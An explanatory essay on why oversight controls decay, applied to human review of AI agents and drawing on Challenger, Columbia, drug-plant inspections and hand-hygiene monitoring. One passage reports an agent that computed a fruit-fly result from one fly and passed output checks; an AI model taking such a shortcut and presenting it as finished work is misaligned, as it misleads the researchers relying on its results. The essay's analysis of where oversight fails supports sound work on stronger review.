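# Why organisational oversight controls decay, and what that implies for human review of AI agents

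## What does it mean for an oversight control to decay?

An oversight control is a check meant to stop or reveal harmful actions, such as an approval, alarm, inspection or audit. A control decays when it catches a shrinking share of the harm it was built to catch. This can go on for years while all the forms and signatures stay in place, as it did with NASA's flight reviews before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

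The same worry now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious, and the usual safeguard is a person who reviews the agent's actions and can refuse them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that test, oversight can be ineffective even when a reviewer is in place, has the authority to refuse actions and leaves a complete record of approvals.

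### Where people check an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who use software agents oversee them in four ways: they set limits in advance, plan together with the agent, watch it run, and review the result. Limits set in advance restrict the agent without anyone having to look at what it does. The checks that depend on a person looking come in roughly this order:

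- Plan review. The agent lists the steps it will take, and a person accepts, changes or rejects the list before work begins. The agent may still depart from the plan later.
- Permission prompts. The agent asks a person to approve one action before carrying it out. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Since August 2026 the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans has been an automated check that screens each action in place of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users can still choose the prompts.
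- Live monitoring. A person follows the agent as it works and interrupts when something looks wrong.
- Review of finished work. A person examines the output, for example the changed code, once the agent has stopped.
- Sign-off before release. Someone approves the work before it reaches customers or a live system. This is often a second person, with no part in the agent's task.
- Later audit. Someone goes back over a past run, or a sample of past decisions, and reconstructs what happened.

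*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115 more. Of those surveyed, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result at the end.

Permission prompts and reviews of finished work miss different problems. A permission prompt typically shows a command but not its effect. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a reviewer who approves running a setup script authorises whatever code it contains without seeing any of it. A review of finished work can miss a faulty method when the result looks acceptable. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compute the average speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average across the flies. The agent used one fly to represent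 the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted margin and the output passed. Researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps.

Retracing agents' steps is slow, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words in total, to answer one geography question.

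### Four kinds of decay

An oversight control can become less effective in at least four ways, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Coverage falls when people check fewer items. With coding agents, this often happens through settings. A user tired of prompts can tell the agent not to ask again about a type of command, or can switch the prompts off altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Some rules are much broader than they look. A standing permission to run any Python program, for example, lets the agent do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically.

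The catch rate falls when reviewers still look at the items but stop fewer of the harmful ones. Tiredness, habit and boredom can all cause this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and people probably under-report this.

The share of dangerous actions a control stops is its coverage multiplied by its catch rate. Suppose 90% of an agent's dangerous actions reach a reviewer, who stops 60% of those. The control then stops 54% of all dangerous actions. If both rates halve, it stops 13.5%, a quarter of what it did before, although neither change looks catastrophic alone.

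The standard shifts when people change their idea of what counts as a problem. The reviewer reads and understands the item but approves it because similar ones have passed before. An agent that writes to a folder outside its project might alarm a team in the first week and seem normal by the tenth. It is hard for a team to measure this kind of decay in itself. If the team tests itself with examples of "bad" actions, it will choose examples that it still considers bad, and its score may not change.

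Skill decays when reviewers lose the knowledge they need to judge, or never acquire it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents itself erodes this knowledge, because people who hand over the work stop practising it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, which holds that the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is to take over when it fails. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI and from older automation, so it is still unclear how fast reviewers of agents lose skill. Rest can restore a catch rate that fell because an expert was tired, but it does not help a reviewer who no longer understands the system.

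In all four cases the reject button still works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts from earlier work four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An organisation can easily confirm causal power by testing the button, but the overseer can gradually lose the other three without any change to the procedure.

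### Why the approval rate cannot reveal decay

Three rates describe how well a review works. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags as harmful. The base rate is the share of reviewed items that are harmful, and it depends on the agent and its tasks, not on the reviewer.

Ordinary records contain none of these, because nobody has marked which items were truly harmful. They do contain the approval rate, so people tend to quote that.

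Suppose an agent produces 1,000 permission prompts, 3 of them dangerous, and the reviewer approves 97%, the share that Anthropic reports for Claude Code. A careful reviewer's 30 rejections include all 3 dangerous prompts and 27 harmless ones that looked doubtful. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate, but each dangerous prompt then has only a 3% chance of being rejected, so this reviewer stops an average of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 dangerous prompts.

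| Per 1,000 prompts | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 970 | 970 |
| Rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Dangerous prompts rejected | 3 | 0.09 |
| Dangerous prompts approved | 0 | 2.91 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 3% |

About nine times in ten, the random reviewer lets all three dangerous actions through. The two approval logs show the same totals.

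The reason is visible in the formula for the rejection rate:

rejection rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

With a base rate of 0.3%, correct rejections can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the rejection rate. If the careful reviewer's catch rate fell from 100% to zero and nothing else changed, rejections would drop from 30 per thousand to 27. Chance alone moves a count of 30 by about five in either direction, so nobody watching the log would notice.

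The approval rate can also make review look worse when it has improved. A reviewer who learns to recognise harmless commands might go from 30 rejections to 10 and still stop all 3 dangerous ones. Approvals would rise to 99%, which could be mistaken for carelessness. Anthropic takes its 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That may well be true, and the company has run a separate test that bears on it, but the approval rate alone can't establish it.

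The catch rate is also not enough without the false-alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows this with AI models as overseers. Giving them a detailed account of how the work was done cut their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. False alarms do further harm when the reviewers are human, because people who repeatedly halt harmless work have a reason to stop checking.

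### Decay or justified trust?

Checking less is sometimes the right response when an agent improves. Suppose a reviewer takes 20 seconds to check each prompt properly and catches every dangerous action. If 3 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, the reviewer spends just under two hours for each dangerous action found. If the agent improves until only 3 in 100,000 are dangerous, that rises to about 185 hours, which most organisations could put to better use.

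The two explanations are hard to separate in Anthropic's usage data. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, according to figures from the same study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets the combination as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and intervene when needed. That seems plausible, since simple inattention would not easily explain more interruptions. But a count of interruptions, like a count of rejections, does not show whether people stop the harmful actions.

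When reviewers relax within a single afternoon, learning is an unlikely explanation, because they have seen too little evidence that the agent is reliable. A rule of thumb in statistics holds that after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Fifty uneventful prompts are therefore compatible with a danger rate of up to 6%, and it takes about 1,000 to support a claim that the rate is below 0.3%. These figures also assume that someone has established that the prompts were harmless. A reviewer who approves without reading learns only that nothing has visibly gone wrong yet, which is weak evidence if the harm is a leaked password or a subtle error in the data.

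Which requests people check less carefully also helps show whether their trust rests on experience. If it does, they should pay less attention when an agent asks to read a file, but as much as before when it asks to delete one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they behave as they say, this is consistent with sensible learning. Reviewers should also become more careful again when the agent gets a new underlying model or moves to an unfamiliar task, since its old record no longer fully applies.

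Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time drops while approval rates stay constant, and whether review time fails to rise as the agent's operations become more complex. They would also track how often reviewers overrule the agent, though a falling overrule rate alone is equally consistent with a better agent and a lazier reviewer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that financial firms gather more direct evidence by checking the quality of a sample of reviews and by testing reviewers with materially wrong proposals, with the action blocked before it can do damage. If approvals are a formality, the profile classes the agent as more autonomous than the firm's policy states.

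The most telling evidence on whether a control has decayed comes from tracking the base rate of errors and the reviewers' catch rate over time. An organisation can estimate the base rate by thoroughly re-examining a random sample of items, including approved ones, and the catch rate by inserting known errors as tests. If the base rate has fallen and the catch rate on serious items has held, the reduced checking looks justified. If the catch rate has dropped while the base rate has not changed, the control has decayed.

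The rate of dangerous actions and the share of them that users catch can fall at the same time. Passi and Singh give a reason to expect this: an agent that nearly always works makes complacency easy. If the rate of dangerous actions drops from 3 per thousand to 1, and the catch rate drops from 90% to 20%, the number that get through rises from 0.3 per thousand to 0.8. Users are then worse off, even though the agent attempts a third as many dangerous actions.

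### Where the law relies on human review

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human review of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, such as remote biometric identification, or its role in products under EU safety law, not merely because it is an agent. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions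 for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* calls the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers asymmetric. Article 14 treats skill and attention mainly as things a good design should make possible. It sets no minimum rate for catching errors and prescribes no test of whether reviewers still catch them after a year of routine use.

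These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

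## How do organisations come to accept warning signs?

The best-known example of a shifting standard is from NASA's space shuttle programme. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were meant to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding O-rings in the boosters, but it had cleared the shuttle to fly at each formal review.

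The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she instead learned from records in the National Archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she proposed a different explanation, the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to treat anomalies as acceptable.

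### How the baseline moved

In Vaughan's account, NASA went through the same cycle again and again:

1. A sign of danger appears, such as an eroded O-ring in a booster that has just flown.
2. Officials acknowledge it as a problem.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials accept the problem as a tolerable risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

When the shuttle came back safely, officials used the damage they had accepted as the baseline for the next review. Engineers then asked whether new damage was much worse than that baseline, and stopped considering how far it departed from the original design.

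Small increases compound quickly under this rule. Suppose reviewers accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before. Ten increases of 20% bring them to about six times the level they first accepted. If they had instead kept the limit at 20% above the first level, they would have refused the second increase.

The shuttle's design allowed for no O-ring erosion. After erosion first occurred, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares Challenger with the later loss of Columbia, treats that first decision as the turning point. Engineers then took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as they now expected.

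*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NASA kept launching space shuttles despite finding damaged O-rings in their boosters. Engineers found erosion on the rings in 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger's last, including 9 of the final 10. Some of the damage reached the secondary O-ring, the backup in case the primary one failed. NASA classified the joint containing the rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. This should have held up launches, but managers repeatedly waived the restriction. One manager responsible for the boosters said afterwards that NASA had seen "no significant difference in risk from previous launches", but those launches included flights with damaged rings.

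### Why the warnings did not cause alarm

In *System Effects*, Vaughan sorts the warnings into mixed, weak and routine signals. A mixed signal is a bad flight followed by good ones. When erosion occurred, engineers would make a small fix, and the next mission would show less damage or none. They concluded that they had understood and solved the problem.

A weak signal is an alarming event with an apparently unrepeatable cause. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad. Gas burned past a joint's primary O-ring and reached the secondary one, so the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realised they needed to test how cold affected the seals. But the secondary O-ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so the tests were given low priority.

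Routine signals are anomalies so frequent that people stop seeing them as anomalies. By 1985 erosion was part of an ordinary flight.

These interpretations leave little that could cause alarm, because frequent damage seems routine, rare damage seems like a fluke, and damage that comes and goes seems fixed whenever it stops. Careful engineers found them persuasive because each can be correct. The shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, and NASA could never have flown it if each one had grounded the fleet.

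NASA managers did halt flights, sometimes for months, when engineers found problems that could clearly bring down a shuttle, such as cracks in a fuel duct or wiring faults. But the same people tolerated damage when the danger was ambiguous and the shuttle kept surviving it.

Accepting erosion also made it harder to object later. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C). They had little data to support the limit, because nobody had treated the cold-weather tests as urgent. NASA managers challenged them to justify it. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, voted without the engineers and withdrew the objection. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C).

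The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that engineers that night had to show that the flight was unsafe, whereas normally they had to show that it was safe. A lack of evidence, which would usually have delayed a launch, therefore counted in favour of going ahead.

### Schedules, budgets and rules

Vaughan gives two further reasons why the drift continued for years. She calls the first the culture of production. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, economical flights, and it depended on Congress for money every year, so schedule and cost became goals alongside technical quality. Managers would delay a launch for a clear threat, but not for a long investigation of damage that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

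NASA's respect for procedure reinforced this, because people who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan's argument differs from the common story of reckless managers. It is more troubling for anyone who designs oversight controls, because an organisation can at least discover that staff bypassed a review, whereas NASA's staff carried out the reviews and the records showed that they had.

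### Overseers who relied on the people they oversaw

Vaughan calls the other part structural secrecy, meaning the way an organisation's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, even when nobody conceals anything. Senior officials at NASA knew that the O-rings eroded, but they lacked an independent view of how dangerous this was.

The main oversight control was the Flight Readiness Review, a four-level process in which officials questioned the engineering case for each launch. It was formal, adversarial and open to everyone. But reviewers at the upper levels depended on the project engineers for data and analysis. Once the project group had judged the erosion safe, the next level up started from that conclusion. Presentations also got shorter on the way up, which removed some of the doubts.

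Extra levels of review add little protection when the reviewers all rely on the same analysis. If four reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, all four miss it only about 6% of the time. If they rely only on one analysis that has a 50% chance of overlooking the flaw, all four miss it 50% of the time. The same problem arises when a person judges an AI agent's work from the agent's own summary.

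A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1986 that NASA's Flight Readiness Reviews had worked as designed. It said the reviews were meant to turn known problems into acceptable risks, and could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already accepted. The Columbia board later added that requiring everyone to sign off had left no individual accountable.

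NASA's safety staff could not correct this. Their money and authority came from the organisation they were checking, and they could not run their own tests to challenge an engineering judgement. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally. An overseer therefore needed both independence from the project and the time and means to examine the evidence directly.

### Columbia and the reforms that did not last

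On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and punctured the left wing. The design requirements prohibited such debris, but foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights. It often damaged the heat-resistant tiles, but NASA expected to replace tiles between missions anyway, so managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance issue.

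In October 2002, two missions before Columbia's last flight, a large piece of foam hit one of the shuttle's boosters. NASA had classed earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but it gave this one the lower status of an "action" item. Managers then postponed the deadline for corrective work until after Columbia's flight. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's damaged wing in orbit, managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could only have done with the pictures.

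Outsiders could see the danger. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer who studies risk, describes a report she delivered to NASA in December 1990. She warned of serious problems with the foam and with weakly bonded tiles, and estimated the risk of an accident caused by the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Her analysis identified a hazard that deserved more than routine repairs, but not the exact failure, because the fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which had a different kind of protection.

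By then NASA had already reorganised itself once in response to Challenger. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had asked for changes to its safety system, its records and its schedule. Some never took the form that the commission intended, and others were later undone, as Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describe:

| Aim after Challenger | What NASA did | Situation before Columbia |
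|---|---|---|
| An independent safety office with direct authority | Created the office in 1986, but without direct authority | Safety offices at NASA's centres still depended for money on the activities they oversaw |
| Enough safety staff | Increased staffing at first | Budget cuts had reduced it again and moved work to contractors |
| Better tracking of anomalies | Set up databases and trend analysis | NASA had no systematic procedure for monitoring trends |
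| A realistic flight schedule | Promised to put safety first | Deadlines for the International Space Station had brought back the pressure |

A government audit in 1990 found that NASA's safety organisation was not independent. In 1996, NASA contracted much of the shuttle's operation to a single company and cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. NASA's outside safety panel reviewed the change that year and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, a separate team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk.

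One reform even helped people dismiss foam strikes. After Challenger, NASA began labelling anomalies within its previous experience "in-family", so that engineers could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes had become familiar, so NASA labelled them in-family.

Vaughan blames this mainly on the White House and Congress, which set ambitious goals and then cut funding. She notes that fading attention may also have played a part. She also warns that hindsight makes the reforms look worse than they were, since nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

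### Do near misses make people feel safer?

Vaughan's account depends on the psychological claim that people who survive a danger come to fear it less. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this directly in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, which defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure.

In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or a failure. The participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors. They rated the manager about as highly for the near miss as for the success, even though luck had prevented a failure, and gave a significantly different rating when the project failed.

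In further experiments, people who were told about near misses chose the riskier option more often than people who weren't, and felt that the risk was lower. In one of these experiments, described in the Dillon and Tinsley supplement, two groups received the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses.

A few safe flights, like a few uneventful permission prompts, justify only a little more confidence. Suppose an engineer thinks an eroding seal carries either a 10% or a 1% chance of disaster per flight, and considers the two equally likely. After one safe flight, the probability that the true risk is 10% falls only from 50% to 48%. After 14 safe flights it is still 21%, and the estimated chance of disaster on the next flight is nearly 3%. The calculation also ignores the damage to the seal, and that damage should make the engineer more worried.

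Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were simply learning in this way. Their analysis suggested instead that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A reviewer could therefore know the correct risk figure and still stop acting on it.

The effect is not universal. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found it when people interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996 that found no such complacency in South Carolina after the first storm missed the state. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports an experiment in which near-losses changed buying and selling when people had to anticipate one another's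 behaviour, but did not change their individual evaluations of the risk. How people interpret a near miss seems to matter at least as much as the near miss itself.

Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley (2013), whose work Sedlar and colleagues summarise, charted the anomalies that NASA reported before and after each shuttle disaster. NASA reported far more anomalies on early missions than on the later missions leading up to the accidents. The researchers thought this was probably because people had stopped reporting familiar anomalies, rather than because engineers had fixed them.

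That fits Vaughan's account, but better hardware would also produce fewer reports, so a falling count is ambiguous in the same way as a rising approval rate. To separate the explanations, someone would have to check inspection records from early and late flights against the same definition of an anomaly.

### Drift without a warning

Organisations can also lose their safety margin without ever reviewing a warning sign. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens in a 1997 model. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to reduce effort, so everyday practice moves away from expensive, laborious methods. Unless something counters these pressures, practice moves towards the boundary of safe operation, where an accident becomes likely.

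The savings from a shortcut are immediate and visible, but the safety boundary usually is not. A shortcut that causes no harm looks like an improvement, and the old procedure begins to seem overcautious. Sedlar and colleagues give the example of clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from an anaesthetic, so the operating room is ready sooner, and on most days this does no harm. Other safeguards may also hide the lost safety margin, because they prevent harm until they too have weakened.

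Vaughan's account and Rasmussen's model suggest different interventions. If people have redefined a known anomaly as acceptable, as Vaughan describes, reviewers can compare it with the original standard. If practice has drifted because each shortcut saves time, as in Rasmussen's model, the comparison will help only briefly unless managers also change the workload or deadlines.

### How well has anyone tested the theory?

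Researchers have used the normalization of deviance to explain accidents in medicine, oil and gas, aviation and railways, but few have tested it. In their review, Sedlar and colleagues found 33 suitable papers, 21 of which relied on secondary data. Most were conceptual or based on accident reports and case studies. The reviewers combined the papers into a general model that includes production pressure, culture and the absence of bad consequences, but they call it preliminary and untested.

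The choice of cases seriously weakens this evidence. Investigators usually look for drift after a disaster, so organisations that drifted and had no accident go uncounted. Suppose nine in ten complex organisations tolerate some known anomaly. Investigators would then find a tolerated anomaly in about nine disasters in ten, even if tolerating anomalies did nothing to cause disasters. To show that drift is dangerous, researchers would need to compare organisations that drifted with ones that did not, or estimate how often organisations that drifted came to harm.

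The Columbia investigation is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's account, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. Her involvement matters less for the downgraded foam reports and the funding of the safety offices, which are matters of record, than for the claim that the same social process produced both accidents.

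The warnings from before the Columbia accident are better evidence, because hindsight could not have shaped them. The 1990 audit and the 1999 review both identified weaknesses that the accident board later found. But the outside panel that approved the 1996 contract saw no unacceptable danger, so outsiders did not reliably recognise the drift either.

The theory still explains how competent people who follow the rules can approve a growing danger, which negligence cannot explain. It also predicts that limits will drift most for anomalies that are ambiguous, slow or expensive to investigate, and so far harmless, and least for those that could obviously lead to disaster. An organisation could check this by listing the anomalies it currently accepts, finding the original limit for each, and seeing which limits have moved furthest.

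Such a comparison would not prove that the organisation was wrong to move the limit, because engineers sometimes learn that a design has more margin than they thought. But they need to explain why the anomaly is harmless, and to test that explanation under conditions in which the anomaly might not be. NASA's engineers could describe what was happening to the O-rings, but according to the Columbia board they never understood why. The theory cannot be used to predict how fast standards will slip or which accepted anomaly will end in an accident.

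## What happens to compliance after a new rule or check is introduced?

NASA's staff held the reviews that the rules required, but the standard they applied changed. In other organisations, people keep the standard but stop doing part of what the rule requires. Studies have tracked compliance in drug factories and hospitals through repeated records from inspectors or sensors. In most of these studies compliance fell, sometimes within a single shift and sometimes over several years, and the likely causes differ.

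### Drug plants between inspections

Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, shock, and renewal*, analysed US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection records from drug plants around the world. They found a widespread tendency for plants to follow their quality routines less closely over time, a decline they call entropy. Pharma Manufacturing points out that this happened even though the law requires the routines and managers know that inspectors will return.

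An FDA inspection or an acquisition by another company halted the decay, while mergers appeared to cause it. In University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand attributes the effect of mergers to distraction, as people worry about their jobs and argue over whose methods to use. In an acquisition, a healthier company usually buys a weaker one and brings better quality controls. Decay also varied a good deal between plants. Firms with several sites tended to show less decay than firms with one, according to a commentary in Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014).

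Inspections in this study both measure compliance and correct lapses, so nobody knows how compliant a plant was between visits. The FDA also doesn't choose plants at random. The study will understate the decay if the FDA returns sooner to plants it distrusts, since the plants with long gaps will then be the better ones, but overstate it if complaints prompt the inspections that end long gaps. *Erratum*, by Anand, Gray and Siemsen, later corrected the sign of one estimate, the one for how the effect of elapsed time depends on the previous inspection's result.

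The FDA paused on-site inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, which offered a rough test. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports figures from *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023). In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones concluded that the plant needed to improve, and by 2021 both shares had doubled. But the plants that the FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it did not inspect, which could explain much of the rise. Cuddy and colleagues also report that longer gaps between inspections were associated with worse compliance, as Anand and colleagues would expect.

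### Hand-washing within a shift

Hospital hand hygiene provides much more detailed data. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off from Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals through 13.7 million occasions when they were supposed to clean their hands. About two-thirds of the caregivers were nurses, according to Newswise's *Hospital Workers Wash Hands Less Frequently Toward End of Shift, Study Finds*. Each caregiver wore a radio badge, and sensors on the soap and gel dispensers recorded whether the wearer used one on entering or leaving a patient's room.

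In AHRQ PSNet's summary, *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), average compliance fell from about 43% in the first hour of work to 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift. The researchers' statistical model estimated the drop at 8.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the starting level. The drop was steeper when the work was more intense. Longer breaks between shifts raised compliance afterwards, especially when the caregiver had worked long hours in the preceding week.

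The same caregivers, with the same badges and the same rule, complied less at the end of the day than at the start, so staff turnover and changes in measurement are unlikely explanations. They knew about the monitoring throughout, so being watched was not the only reason they complied. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*, Milkman adds that neither the time of day nor the individual caregiver explains the decline.

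That leaves fatigue as the most plausible cause. The researchers suggest that tired people prioritise their main task, here treating patients, and neglect secondary ones. The sensors could not record tiredness. Busy nurses might also skip the gel to save time, but time pressure alone would not explain why compliance improves on the next shift after a longer break.

The researchers' estimate of the consequences is much less reliable. Using a ratio from Swiss hospitals, they calculated that raising hand-washing compliance by 8.7 points across the US could prevent up to 1.2 million infections a year. That upper figure exceeds the total number of such infections that the US Centers for Disease Control counted in acute care hospitals in 2011, which was a little over 700,000.

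### When monitoring starts, continues and stops

Most of the same team then studied the monitoring itself. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, examined more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals, some for as long as three and a half years. Their main measure was the number of dispenser uses per bed per day. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* gives the results:

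- In the 17 days before individual monitoring began, the average was 28.4 uses. It jumped to 46 at launch, a rise of 62%.
- Use went on rising and peaked in month 20.
- It then declined, and three years after launch it was back to the level of the first month.

Staff without badges did not change their habits, so a general campaign or an outbreak of infection is unlikely to have caused the initial jump in compliance. With individual monitoring, compliance in the first month was far above its earlier level, and the monitoring was still having an effect after three years. The study's estimate that the gain would take ten years to disappear is a long extrapolation from about 16 months of decline.

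Staff turnover is a more plausible alternative explanation for the later decline than for the earlier jump. By the third year, some staff had presumably joined after the launch, and they may never have received the same explanation or felt the same novelty. To test this, researchers would need to plot dispenser use separately for original staff and newcomers. The measure also has a weakness, because dispenser uses per bed can fall when caregivers enter rooms less often.

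Some units stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often the dispensers were used. Dispenser use in those units fell to 28.4 per bed per day, compared with 35 before the study. (The match with the earlier 28.4, an average over all the units, is a coincidence.) The researchers suspect "crowding out", in which fear of penalties replaces a caregiver's own motivation, leaving no motivation once the penalties end. Dai concedes in Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* that they have no data on the underlying psychology. There are more ordinary explanations. These units began well above the general average, and unusually high figures tend to drift back towards the average. A hospital that has lost interest in hand hygiene may also be more likely to end the monitoring.

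A smaller trial suggests that compliance depends partly on a check's novelty. A rehabilitation unit in Toronto monitored the use of its hand hygiene dispensers three times, at six-month intervals (*Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?*, Becker's ASC Review). Dispenser use rose when the system was in place but declined as it ran continuously, until a new monitoring period ended the decline.

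Some evidence suggests that a new check can have lasting benefits. In *Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients*, Genovesi reports that infections at 25 hospitals were 47% lower in 2024 than before they installed a monitoring system. However, Genovesi works for the company that sells the system, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes at those hospitals. Hospitals that saw no benefit may also have stopped being clients and so been left out of the comparison.

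### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist, published in 2009, asks a team to confirm points such as the patient's identity before, during and after an operation. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* tracks its use in 289 operations under general anaesthetic at one hospital, over the eight months after it was introduced there in 2012. Staff filled in a checklist for 41 of 46 operations (89%) in May, soon after the training, but for only 7 of 38 (18%) in November.

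Staff had dealt with every item on only 14 of the 41 forms in May and 1 of the 7 in November. The share of all operations with a complete checklist fell from 30% to under 3%.

The monthly figures leave out 46 forms that had no date. If all of them came from the last three months, compliance in those months would be 71% instead of 28%, and there would be no decline. That is very unlikely, but staff who grow careless may also stop writing the date, so compliance probably fell less than the table shows.

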